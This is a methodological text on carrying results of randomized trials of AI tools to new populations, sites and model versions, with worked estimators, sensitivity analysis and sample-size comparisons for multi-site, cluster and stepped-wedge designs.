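Replacing a site that refuses with the next one on the list keeps the strata in proportion, but the trial then includes only sites that agreed to take part. Suppose the assistant saves 8 minutes at willing clinics and 2 at reluctant ones in every stratum. The trial would match the chain on every characteristic in step 2 and still estimate 8 minutes. Synthetic purposive sampling has the same weakness, because a weighted average of willing clinics may resemble a reluctant clinic in everything except willingness to take part.

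Allcott recommends putting extra effort into recruiting especially reluctant partners. For an AI trial, that could mean paying for a clinic's staff time or doing the technical setup. A chain that owns all 400 clinics could more simply draw 20 by lot and require them to take part, although the result would then describe only the chain's own clinics.

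## Carrying a result to a new setting

Even well-chosen trial sites rarely cover every place where people will later want the tool. The only trial available to the manager of a rural clinic may have been run in a city, and a school may be buying a newer version than the one researchers tested. Statisticians have methods for carrying a result over to such cases. These methods require the full data from the trial and a description of the people in the new setting, but not those people's outcomes.

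### Generalizing and transporting

Suppose a chain of 400 clinics runs a trial in 20 of them. Estimating the effect in all 400 is called generalizing, because the trial drew its sites from that population. Estimating it in another company's clinics is called transport, because those clinics could never have been in the trial. *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* also counts a different period as a different population, so using this year's trial to predict next year's effect in the same chain is transport too.

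Researchers define transport in slightly different ways. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, use the term when the target population includes anyone who was not eligible for the trial. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) uses it when the trial was not embedded in the target population and researchers sampled the two separately. The calculations are much the same under either definition, but transport depends more heavily on their assumptions.

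### The argument and its weak points

The argument from a trial to a target population has four premises:

1. In the trial, chance alone decided who got the tool, so the difference between the arms is an effect of the tool.
2. The tool and the alternative to it are the same in both places.
3. People with the same measured characteristics gain the same on average in both places. In other words, no unmeasured moderator differs between them.
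4. Every kind of person in the target population also occurs in the trial. This is overlap.

If all four are true, then

target effect = Σ (trial effect for people of kind x) × (share of kind x in the target population)

where the sum runs over every kind of person x, such as novices and experts.

Randomization makes the comparison sound at the start of a trial, but participants' behavior can bias it later. Some developers in METR's trial, for example, left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI. Adjusting the result for the target population does not remove such bias.

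The assumption that the treatment is the same in the new setting is probably the hardest to defend for AI tools. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports only the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that it tested. Dahabreh and colleagues add that taking part in a trial must not itself change outcomes, which it might if the vendor sends trainers only to the trial sites. A firm that gives everyone the tool may also create spillovers that a small trial did not.

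Researchers cannot test the premise about unmeasured moderators without outcomes from the target population. With AI tools, the characteristics that matter may be ones nobody records, such as how readily a doctor overrules a suggestion. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, note that many methods assume the unobserved variables behave the same way in both populations once researchers adjust for the observed ones, and cite recent evidence against this assumption.

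Overlap is easier to check, because researchers can look for kinds of people who are common in the target population but rare or absent in the trial, such as developers who refuse to work without AI. Overlap also decreases as researchers adjust for more characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 kinds of people, and a trial of 500 people must miss more than half of them.

### Three ways to adjust for who is there

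Suppose an AI assistant raises a work-quality score by 0.20 standard deviations for novices and 0.02 for experts. Novices make up 70% of the trial's participants but 30% of the workers at the firm that wants to buy the tool.

| | Effect | Share of trial | Share of target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.20 | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 30% | 70% | 2.33 |
| Average effect | | 0.146 | 0.074 | |

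A firm that relied on the trial's average would expect twice the benefit it would get. Dahabreh and colleagues give three kinds of formula to correct for this. Each estimates the average outcome in the target population under arm a (1 with the tool, 0 without), and the effect is the difference between the two averages.

**Modeling outcomes.** Researchers use the trial data to predict the outcome gₐ(x) for someone of kind x in arm a, then average the predictions over the people in the target population:

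estimate for arm a = average of gₐ(x) over the target population

In the example this gives an effect of 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074.

**Weighting.** Researchers pool the trial with the target sample and estimate p(x), the probability that a person of kind x in the pooled data is in the trial. They then take a weighted average of the actual outcomes Y in arm a:

estimate for arm a = Σ wY / Σ w, where w = (1 − p(x)) / (p(x) × eₐ)

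Here eₐ is the share of trial participants assigned to arm a. It is the same for everyone in that arm, so it cancels out, leaving the odds of being in the target population rather than the trial. With 1,000 people from each, those odds are 300/700 = 0.43 for novices and 700/300 = 2.33 for experts. Weighted by these odds, the trial's 700 novices count as 300 and its 300 experts count as 700.

**Combining the two.** The doubly robust estimate starts from the outcome model and adds a weighted average of that model's errors in the trial:

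estimate for arm a = average of gₐ(x) over the target population + Σ w(Y − gₐ(x)) / Σ w

A doubly robust estimate is correct in large samples if either the outcome model or the weights are right. Suppose the outcome model ignores experience and predicts an effect of 0.146 for everyone. That is 0.054 too low for novices, who make up 30% of the new setting, and 0.126 too high for experts, who make up the other 70%. With the right weights, the correction is 0.3 × 0.054 − 0.7 × 0.126 = −0.072, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 0.074. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average zero and the estimate stays at 0.074. If both are wrong, because the model ignores experience and the weights are all equal, the estimate is 0.146.

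All these adjustments reduce precision because they rely on the kinds of people the trial had few of. In the example, the 1,000 participants provide as much information about the target population as about 570 people drawn from it would. If experts had been only 5% of the trial, each would get a weight of 14, and the 1,000 participants would provide as much information as about 100 people. Researchers often cap extreme weights, as *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population* did when it weighted a trial of 51,274 people to match a national survey. Capping makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

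Dahabreh and colleagues compared the methods in simulated trials of about 200 people, where those who would gain most were more likely to join. The true effect in the target population was about 0.9, and the unadjusted trial estimate was too high by 0.77. All the adjustments removed most or all of that error, but the weighted estimates varied nearly four times as much from one simulated trial to the next as those from outcome modeling. The variability of the doubly robust estimates was much closer to that of outcome modeling. Every model in the simulations had the right form, which favors outcome modeling, since researchers with real data don't know the right form.

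In real data the adjustment is sometimes small. The same authors used a trial of heart surgery in which 780 of 2,099 eligible patients agreed to randomization. Surgery's estimated reduction in the 10-year risk of death was 3.0 percentage points among participants and, after adjustment, 1.3 to 1.9 points among those who refused, though all the confidence intervals include zero. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) reports an HIV trial in which a drug combination raised two-year survival without disease progression or similar events by 13 points. The gain fell to 10 points after adjustment to match an American cohort with early-stage infection.

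### Choosing what to adjust for

Adjusting for the wrong characteristic can make an estimate worse. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, use selection diagrams to work out which adjustments are right. A causal diagram joins variables with arrows from causes to effects. A selection diagram adds a marker, S, pointing at each variable that may arise differently in the two settings. Leaving the marker off a variable means assuming that it arises the same way in both. *Transporting*, an introduction to the subject, draws such a diagram for applying the results of an aspirin trial among male physicians to other American men.

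*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives three basic diagrams, which have close counterparts in AI trials.

- The marker points at experience, which changes how much the tool helps. Researchers should reweight by experience, as above.
- The marker points at job title, which reflects experience but doesn't affect the gain. Suppose half the staff are novices at both firms, so the true effect is 0.11 at each. The trial firm calls only its experts "senior", while the target firm also gives that title to 60% of its novices. Reweighting by title would treat 80% of the target's staff as experts and give 0.056. The right course is to leave the trial's estimate alone.
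- The marker points at something the tool changes, such as how much of its advice people follow. Suppose staff follow 60% of the advice in the trial and 20% in the target firm. If the tool works only through the advice people follow, and following it helps equally in both places, the effect at the target is a third of the trial's. Researchers would need a short pilot at the target firm to learn the 20%.

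If the marker points at the outcome, the tool may work differently in the new setting for reasons nobody has measured, and no calculation can recover the effect without outcome data from there. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a criterion for deciding, for any diagram, whether the data can identify the effect in the new setting. The answer is reliable only if the diagram is accurate, and an accurate diagram for an AI tool moving between hospitals with different managers, records and habits may need a marker on almost every variable.

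### A site feature that nobody measured

Suppose every site in the trial of novices and experts had a trainer on hand, and nobody recorded it. Without a trainer, everyone gains 0.08 less, so novices gain 0.12 and experts lose 0.06. The target firm has no trainers, so its true effect is 0.3 × 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.06 = −0.006. All three estimators still give 0.074, even though they adjust correctly for experience. Adding participants at the same sites would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

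Researchers can't correct for a trainer they don't know about, but they can work out how much a hidden feature would have to matter to change the decision. This is sensitivity analysis. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) does it by having researchers state how far the outcomes of similar people might differ between the trial and the target, then subtracting that difference. For a feature that a site either has or lacks,

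corrected effect = estimate − (extra gain at sites with the feature) × (share of people at such sites in the trial − share in the target)

if those shares are the same for novices as for experts. The table applies this to the estimate of 0.074.

| Extra gain with the feature | Shares differ by 25 points | By 50 points | By 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| 0.10 | 0.049 | 0.024 | −0.026 |
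| 0.15 | 0.037 | −0.001 | −0.076 |

Someone who would buy the tool for any gain above 0.03 can see which combinations would change their decision, and then judge whether any of them is realistic. That judgment has to come from knowledge of the sites, because the trial data cannot provide it.

### Why site characteristics need many sites

It would be better to record which sites have trainers and adjust for it. The trial then has to include enough sites with trainers and enough without. This is hard, as Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer explain in a study of job training described below, because a site characteristic takes only one value at each site, however many people enroll there. With two sites, researchers can fit a straight line through the two values but have no data left to check it.

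Suppose a trial should detect a difference of 0.08 standard deviations in the effect with 80% power.

- If the difference is between two equally common kinds of person, such as novices and experts, the trial needs about 19,600 people. They could all come from ten large sites, provided the gap between the two kinds is the same at each.
- If it is between sites with and without a trainer, and other differences between sites have a standard deviation of 0.10, the trial needs about 98 sites of 400 people each. Even with unlimited people at every site, it would need about 49 sites. With ten sites, the smallest difference it could detect is about 0.18.

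The same limit applies when researchers randomize clusters. *Extending inferences from a cluster randomized trial to a target population* (2022) adapts the doubly robust estimator by replacing each person's outcome with the cluster's average and modeling the probability that a whole cluster takes part. A trial with 16 clinics then provides 16 observations for estimating how participating clinics differ from others.

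### Tests against a known answer

When several places have run similar trials, researchers can set one result aside, predict it from the others and measure the error. Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, did this with four randomized trials of American job-training programs from the 1980s. They first dropped groups that were missing or rare at some sites, including men and women with children under six, so that the sites had comparable participants.

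The first test used the control groups. No site let its control group use the program, so differences between programs can't explain a wrong prediction for these groups. For San Diego's controls who had worked in the previous year, predicted first-year earnings were off by $181, or 5%, which could easily be chance. For those who had not worked, they were off by $285, or 28%, which is too much to be chance. Predictions based on a single site were generally worse. Using only Arkansas's data raised the $181 error to $1,278.

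Hotz and colleagues conclude that the method works fairly well for people with recent jobs and badly for people without. But they tested predictions of average earnings, and a buyer needs to know the effect. An error that is equal in both arms cancels out when the effect is calculated. Subtracting their published errors for controls from those for trainees gives the effects that the other three sites would have predicted for women without recent jobs.

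| Program | Actual effect on first-year earnings | Effect predicted from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego | $360 | about $320 |
| Arkansas | $330 | about −$15 |
| Baltimore | $190 | about $160 |
| Virginia | $70 | about $260 |

The predicted effects for San Diego and Baltimore are close to the actual ones, even though the predictions of average earnings there were off by hundreds of dollars. Based on its prediction, Arkansas would have turned down a program that worked, and Virginia would have expected a much larger effect than it got. Each actual effect has a standard error of $110–160, so part of the difference between predicted and actual effects is noise.

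With only four sites, Hotz and colleagues could do little about differences between places. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii had far more sites in *From Local to Global* (2015). They used a natural experiment that happens everywhere. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are, on average, about 4 percentage points more likely to have a third. In the 2019 revision, they predicted this effect in each of 142 census samples, from 61 countries, using the other samples.

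Adjusting for characteristics of the country, such as income per head and the share of women who work, cut the prediction errors much more than adjusting for the mothers' ages and education. When the outcome was whether the mother had a job, adjusting for individual characteristics hardly helped. The errors were close to zero between similar countries, which supports the method. But a difference of one standard deviation in a single country characteristic, such as education or income, typically added an error of 5 to 10 points, which is larger than the effect itself.

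Predictions also improved as censuses accumulated. In the earlier version of the study, errors from the best-matched earlier sample ranged from −5 to +8 points at first, and from −3 to +2 points after 1985. The later errors are still large compared with an effect of 4 points. This is also an easier case than AI, since having two sons or two daughters is much the same "treatment" in any country, while an AI tool varies with its version, setup and training. The results point to a problem for small trials, because the characteristics that mattered most here were those of places, and a trial with a dozen sites can barely adjust for them.

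Many people skip the adjustment and assume that a program will do elsewhere what it did in the study they read. Vivalt (2019) tested this assumption in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, using 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development program. For the median combination of program and outcome, one study correctly predicted the sign of another's effect 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The typical error was 2.15 times the average effect. Collins, in *Generalisability*, reports worse figures from the published version, at 61% and about 2.49 times. Predictions of the sign were at least 90% reliable for only a few combinations, such as bed nets against malaria.

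Vivalt (2020) found that programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. It seems plausible that AI tools would likewise have smaller effects once the researchers and the vendor's engineers have left.

The stated margins of error don't make up for this. *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics* (Schorfheide and You, 2025) used baseline studies to predict the results of later validation studies, and found that the probabilities researchers report don't match how often the predictions come true. An estimate carried to a single new site also needs a prediction interval, because sites differ even after adjustment.

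### From private clinics in Nairobi to rural public ones

Nobody seems to have published a transport analysis of a randomized trial of an AI tool. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* reviews the field and lists applications that include trials of heart surgery and blood-pressure treatment. The same methods would work on an AI trial if its researchers had data on individuals, as the researchers who ran the Kenyan trial of AI Consult do.

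A health ministry might use that trial to decide whether to put the assistant in rural public clinics. All 16 trial clinics belong to one private chain, so no rural public clinic could have taken part, and overlap fails for location and ownership. Dahabreh and colleagues explain that researchers can still proceed, but only if they believe that whether a clinic is rural or public makes no difference after adjusting for other characteristics.

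It is difficult to believe that the assistant would have the same effect in a rural clinic as in the Nairobi trial. A rural clinic may run out of the drug the assistant recommends, or be hours from the hospital it suggests. The assistant reads what clinical officers type into the clinic chain's own record system, so a clinic that keeps paper records would need a different product. Differences in patients' ages and symptoms are easier to handle, because the trial included thousands of patients, though probably few with diseases that are rare in Nairobi.

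The predicted benefit also depends on whether the odds ratio or the difference in failure rates stays the same in the new setting. The trial's odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, or about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients at the trial's 2% failure rate. Suppose that without the assistant, treatment fails for 6% of patients in the rural clinics. The assistant prevents about 13 failures per 1,000 there if the odds ratio is the same, but about 5 if the difference is the same. Each is an assumption about how the tool works, and the trial doesn't show which is right. If the odds ratio is the same, its confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 implies anything from 26 fewer failures per 1,000 to about 5 more. That range doesn't account for any differences between the clinics other than the failure rate.

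Researchers can sometimes make the weaker claim that an effect will have the same sign in a new setting. Egami and Hartman, in *Elements of External Validity*, propose doing this with a study that deliberately varied its settings, treatments or outcomes. This would not help with treatment failure, the outcome that matters most, because the Kenyan trial did not establish the sign of that effect. It might support the claim that officers would write better notes. For the decision about patients, the ministry would learn more from a modest trial in its own clinics than from any reanalysis of the Nairobi data.

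### From a 2025 model to its successor

By the time a trial of an AI tool is published, the vendor has often replaced the model. Reweighting the participants can't correct for this, even if the trial covered exactly the people and sites a buyer cares about, because none of them used the new version.

Extrapolating from benchmark scores is risky when few models have been tested. Suppose a model that scored 60 saved clinicians 4 minutes a day, and one that scored 70 saved 6. A straight line predicts that a model scoring 80 will save 8, but the two trials are equally consistent with savings levelling off at 6 minutes, when clinicians' remaining time goes to checking the draft rather than writing it. Each model has one score, just as each site has one location, so the sample size for estimating how time saved varies with score is the number of models tested.

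Data from an earlier trial can still help test a new model if the old and new models often give the same advice. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes running the new model on the earlier trial's patient records and reusing the data from patients for whom the two models agree. The method applies only to AI models that estimate a patient's risk to guide tests or treatment.

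Suppose the models agree on 85% of patients, and the old trial found 4 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 among them. The new model's effect on the other 15% is unknown, but researchers are confident that it lies between 20 fewer and 20 more failures per 1,000. The overall effect is then between 0.4 and 6.4 fewer failures per 1,000, so researchers can conclude that the new model helps, but not exactly how much.

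The method is harder to apply to an LLM assistant, which seldom produces the same text twice, so researchers would have to define what counts as the same advice. Clinicians may also follow the same advice more often when it comes from a model they trust more. And if the old assistant helped to write the records, the new one would be reading notes that clinicians would not have written on their own.

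Researchers can also run a new trial that compares the successor with the old model, as METR's pilot did with two Anthropic models. If the old version saved 6 minutes a day compared with no assistant, and the new one saves 3 more, the successor saves 9 minutes only if the old version still saves 6 for the people in the second trial. After a year with the assistant, they may have become slower at writing notes unaided, or they may have learned to get more out of it. A clinic that already pays for the old version can ignore this problem because it only needs to know the 3-minute difference.

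## How many sites, how many people: a worked plan

The choice between designs depends on numbers that planners can work out before a trial starts. Suppose a company runs 40 clinics with 100 staff each and wants to test a note-writing assistant. The outcome is daily writing time, scaled to have a variance of 1, with an intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.05. The true effect varies between clinics with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.10. If writing time has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, as in the first section, an effect of 0.10 is 3 minutes a day.

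The planners can compare designs by the smallest effect each would detect with 80% power, which is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Every design below uses 4,000 measurements, one per staff member, to keep the comparison fair.

### Randomizing staff within clinics

With J clinics, n staff in each and half of them assigned the assistant, the variance of the estimated average effect is

τ²/J + 4(1 − ρ)/(Jn)

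The first term arises because the effect differs between clinics and the 40 in the trial are a sample of those the company cares about. The second comes from chance differences between the staff in the two arms. Differences between clinics in how long notes take don't add to the variance, because each clinic has staff in both arms. The variance is 0.00025 + 0.00095 = 0.0012, the standard error is 0.035, and the smallest detectable effect is about 0.10, or 3 minutes.

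Adding staff shrinks only the second term, while adding clinics shrinks both. *Assessing the Precision of Multisite Trials* (Bloom and Spybrook, 2016) compares ways of dividing 1,000 people among sites, with τ set at 0.15. A trial with five sites of 200 people could detect an effect as small as 0.30, and one with 200 sites of five people could detect an effect as small as 0.13.

Adjusting for each person's earlier writing time can also improve precision without recruiting more people. If earlier writing time explains 40% of the variation within clinics, the second term falls by 40%, and the detectable effect falls to 0.08.

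The planners have to guess τ, and 0.10 is fairly optimistic. According to *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness* (2024), a reanalysis of 16 large multi-site trials found values from 0 to 0.35. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials* (Raudenbush and Liu, 2000) calls a variance of 0.05 between sites small, which corresponds to a τ of 0.22. At τ = 0.35, the trial could detect only an average effect of 0.18 or more, and if the average were 0.18, the assistant would do harm in about 30% of clinics.

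### Randomizing whole clinics

If 20 clinics get the assistant and 20 don't, the variance is

4[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]/J + 2τ²/J

The first term is the usual variance multiplied by the design effect. The second is larger than before because only half the clinics show what the assistant does. The total is 0.00645, and the smallest detectable effect is 0.22, or nearly 7 minutes. (With 40 clinics the exact multiplier is closer to 2.87, which gives 0.23.)

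| Design | 40 clinics, 100 staff each | 40 clinics, 400 staff each | 80 clinics, 100 staff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize staff within clinics | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Randomize whole clinics | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

When a trial randomizes whole clinics, adding 12,000 staff at the same clinics barely improves it, while adding 4,000 staff at new clinics improves it a lot.

New clinics are usually expensive, though. Say it costs $10,000 to bring in a clinic and $100 to measure each staff member, so the plan above costs $800,000. The number of staff per clinic that gives the most precision for a fixed budget is

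n = √[(cost per clinic / cost per person) × 4(1 − ρ)/(4ρ + 2τ²)]

which is about 42. The company could then afford 56 clinics, but the detectable effect would fall only from 0.22 to 0.21, so it's hardly worth the trouble of finding 16 more. If the company randomizes staff within clinics, the same reasoning gives about 195 people per clinic, so it should measure everyone.

### What the extra precision costs

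The within-clinic trial looks far more precise, but the spillovers described earlier can shrink the difference it measures. If 30% of the benefit leaks to the control arm, the true effect must be at least 0.14 for the trial to detect it reliably. Randomizing whole clinics could detect a smaller true effect than randomizing staff only if the leak exceeded about 57%. The company may still prefer to randomize clinics if it plans to give the assistant to everyone, because that trial measures what happens when a whole clinic adopts it.

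A trial that randomizes whole clinics also provides almost no information about how much effects vary between clinics. Each clinic is in only one arm, so nobody can estimate the effect at any single clinic.

The within-clinic trial can estimate how much the effect varies between clinics, but not precisely. With 40 clinics of 100 staff and a true τ of 0.10, it has only about a 29% chance of finding statistically significant variation. As Raudenbush and Liu point out, adding staff at each clinic raises this chance more than adding clinics does. If the company could study 16,000 people, the chance would rise to about 93% with 400 people at each of 40 clinics, and to about 68% with 100 at each of 160 clinics. The 160-clinic design would give the better estimate of the average effect.

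### A stepped wedge with four steps

The company could instead give the assistant to ten clinics at a time. There are five periods, the first with no assistant anywhere, and researchers measure a different 20 staff at each clinic in each period. For a trial with S equal steps and m staff measured per clinic and period, the model by Hussey and Hughes described earlier gives a variance of

[6(1 − ρ) / (Jm(S − 1/S))] × [1 + ρ(Sm + m − 1)] / [1 + ρ(Sm/2 + m − 1)]

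With S = 4 and m = 20 this is 0.00286, and the smallest detectable effect is 0.15. This design improves on randomizing whole clinics because it compares each clinic with its own earlier results.

That figure assumes that the effect is the same in every clinic and constant from the first period of use. Relaxing the first assumption requires only a slightly larger trial, but relaxing the second requires a much larger one. The table also includes a parallel trial that takes half its measurements before launch, with 50 staff measured at each clinic before launch and a different 50 after. The figures for the parallel trials allow for a τ of 0.10.

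| Design and analysis, with 4,000 measurements | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|
| Whole clinics, measured once | 0.22 |
| Whole clinics, half measured before launch | 0.17 |
| Stepped wedge, one constant effect, identical in all clinics | 0.15 |
| Stepped wedge, one constant effect, τ = 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Stepped wedge, separate effect for each exposure period, average of the four | 0.22 |
| Stepped wedge, separate effects, fourth period of use only | 0.36 |

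The stepped wedge is therefore more precise than a simple parallel trial, but it has almost no advantage over a parallel trial with a baseline. It loses that small advantage if the benefit grows or fades with use, which is likely for a tool people have to learn. After four periods of use, the parallel trial with a baseline can detect an effect of 0.17, compared with 0.36 for the stepped wedge, because the parallel trial still has 20 clinics without the assistant at the end.

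All of these figures except the first also assume that slow clinics stay slow throughout the trial. If clinics' relative speeds change from one period to the next, comparisons with earlier periods are less informative.

### What to settle before the first clinic starts

**The estimand** for this trial could be the difference in average daily writing time, in the sixth month after launch, between staff assigned the assistant and staff assigned to keep their current dictation software. It would include all eligible staff, whether or not they use what they were assigned, and count each person equally. The planners should calculate the sample size for this effect, not for the larger effect on users.

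The planners need to decide whether to freeze the model, accept updates and log them, or randomize them. They also need to record more than the product's name. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 74 reports of 73 medical trials and found that only 23% fully described the model version and only 27% gave the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything). They recommend reporting the exact version, the date of use, and whether people reached the model through a web page or a programming interface. They add that output also depends on the system prompt and on the settings that control how much the answers vary. In one simulation they cite, GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy on four emergency cases fell from 100% to 89% when researchers raised only the temperature, one of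 these settings, from 0 to 1.

**Logs of use and refusals.** In the Wisconsin scribe trial, Afshar and colleagues used pilot data to set a minimum use of 48% of eligible notes, three standard deviations below the average. Managers used this threshold to decide who kept a license. That is sensible management, but researchers must still analyze people in their assigned arm after they lose a license. The trial also excluded clinicians who were unwilling to give up an existing scribe. Researchers should count such exclusions along with other refusals.

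If researchers test for a benefit at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, a useless assistant has about a 14% chance of passing. A common remedy is to stop early for benefit only if p is below 0.001. Rules for stopping because of harm should be easier to trigger, and the budget has to cover the checking. In Wisconsin, professional coders spent 598 hours reviewing the diagnoses in notes. The team then built an LLM to do this work. Its compliance scores correlated with the coders' at 0.97, although it found only 66% of the diagnosis codes they found. Afshar and colleagues also wrote down in advance how managers would respond to different results.

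**Registration.** A dated public registry entry shows which outcome the researchers chose before they saw the data. If they test ten independent outcomes at the 5% level and the assistant has no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one looks significant. If the vendor changes the product and the plan has to change, the researchers can amend the entry and give the reason.

### Reporting standards for an AI trial

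Researchers planning this trial in late 2026 have to combine several checklists. SPIRIT covers protocols, which describe a trial before it starts, and CONSORT covers reports of results. Both have new general versions. Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, list 34 items for a protocol. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, list 30 for a report, including several that matter for a multi-site AI trial:

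- how researchers chose the sites and the people delivering the treatment
- how staff actually delivered and used the treatment, and what else participants received
- what changed after the trial began, and why
- any interim analyses and the rules for stopping

The checklists for AI and for cluster trials are older than the new CONSORT statement. CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, its companion for protocols, date from 2020. According to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the 2010 version of CONSORT, which Hopewell and colleagues say nobody should use any more. They plan to align the extensions with the new statement and recommend using the existing ones until then. The EQUATOR Network, which lists reporting guidelines, dates the extension for cluster trials to 2012 and the one for stepped-wedge cluster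 trials to 2018.

A company that randomizes whole clinics should follow CONSORT 2025, CONSORT-AI and the 2012 CONSORT extension for cluster trials. If it chooses a stepped-wedge design, it should replace the 2012 extension with the 2018 extension for stepped-wedge trials.

A trial report could meet every item in CONSORT-AI and still describe the assistant poorly. Ko and colleagues point out that none of its items requires the system prompt or the model's settings, and that writing "GPT-4" partly satisfies the item on versions, although several quite different models have had that name. Of the 74 reports, the nine that cited CONSORT-AI fully reported 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% in the others, but they were no better at describing the version.

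Hopewell and colleagues also stress that CONSORT isn't a guide to designing a trial or a measure of its quality. A well-reported trial can still be too small. Half the trials in Ko and colleagues' review had 100 participants or fewer, and even with individual randomization, a trial of 100 people can detect only effects of about 0.56 standard deviations or larger.

### One central trial or several linked ones

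One company that owns all 40 clinics can run a single trial. If the clinics belong to eight organizations with five each, one team can run a central trial only if all eight accept its protocol, start date and data system. Alternatively, the organizations can run eight linked trials, one each. They agree beforehand on the tool and its version, the comparator, the outcome and when to measure it, and they pool the data on individuals at the end.

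An organization running a within-clinic trial alone in five clinics could detect effects no smaller than about 0.36, using the larger multiplier that so few clinics require. The eight trials pooled could match the central trial's 0.10 if they all follow the same protocol. If differences in training, timing and measurement make the trials' effects vary by a further standard deviation of 0.10, the variance of the pooled estimate rises by 0.10²/8 and the detectable effect rises to about 0.14, or closer to 0.16 with the multiplier for eight trials.

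Researchers can also pool separately planned trials. *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2015) combines seven experiments on small loans with a model like the one in the section on site differences. As with shrinkage, the model assumes that researchers know nothing beforehand that would let them rank the sites by effect, which statisticians call exchangeability. Researchers can relax this assumption by adjusting for a known characteristic, such as the version each site used, but with only seven trials they can adjust for very little.

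The Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) program falls between the two approaches. Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation fund it to evaluate AI decision support for frontline health workers in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered up to $3 million per evaluation. It required applicants to meet common reporting standards and let others combine their findings with those of other studies, but each team could choose its own tool and method. EVAH's *Research Projects* includes a cluster-randomized trial in two Indian states and a non-randomized evaluation in a district of Uganda. Letting teams choose suits health ministries that want answers about their own tools. But if the Indian and Ugandan results differ, nobody will be able to tell how much of the difference comes from the place, the tool or the method.

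Linked trials under a strict common protocol are better for testing whether one tool works under different managers. They include organizations that would never join a central trial, and if one withdraws, the other seven can continue. A central trial makes it easier to keep everyone on the same version of the tool, and it is simpler when one organization controls all the sites.

### Which design for which question

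| Question | Design | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant help the staff who get it? | Randomize staff within clinics | Benefits may leak to the control arm |
| How much does the effect vary between clinics? | Randomize staff within many clinics, with many staff in each | Small differences are hard to detect |
| What happens when a whole clinic gets it? | Randomize clinics, with a baseline | Needs many clinics |
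| Does it work in a rollout that has to go ahead? | Stepped wedge | Imprecise if the effect changes with use |
| Do staff without it gain or lose? | Randomize the share of staff who get it | Needs even more clinics |
| Do people lose skill? | Randomize when the assistant is taken away | Staff may refuse to give it up |
| Is the new version better than the old one? | Randomize the update among current users | No comparison with having no AI |
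| Does it work under other managers? | Linked trials with a common protocol | Protocols drift apart |
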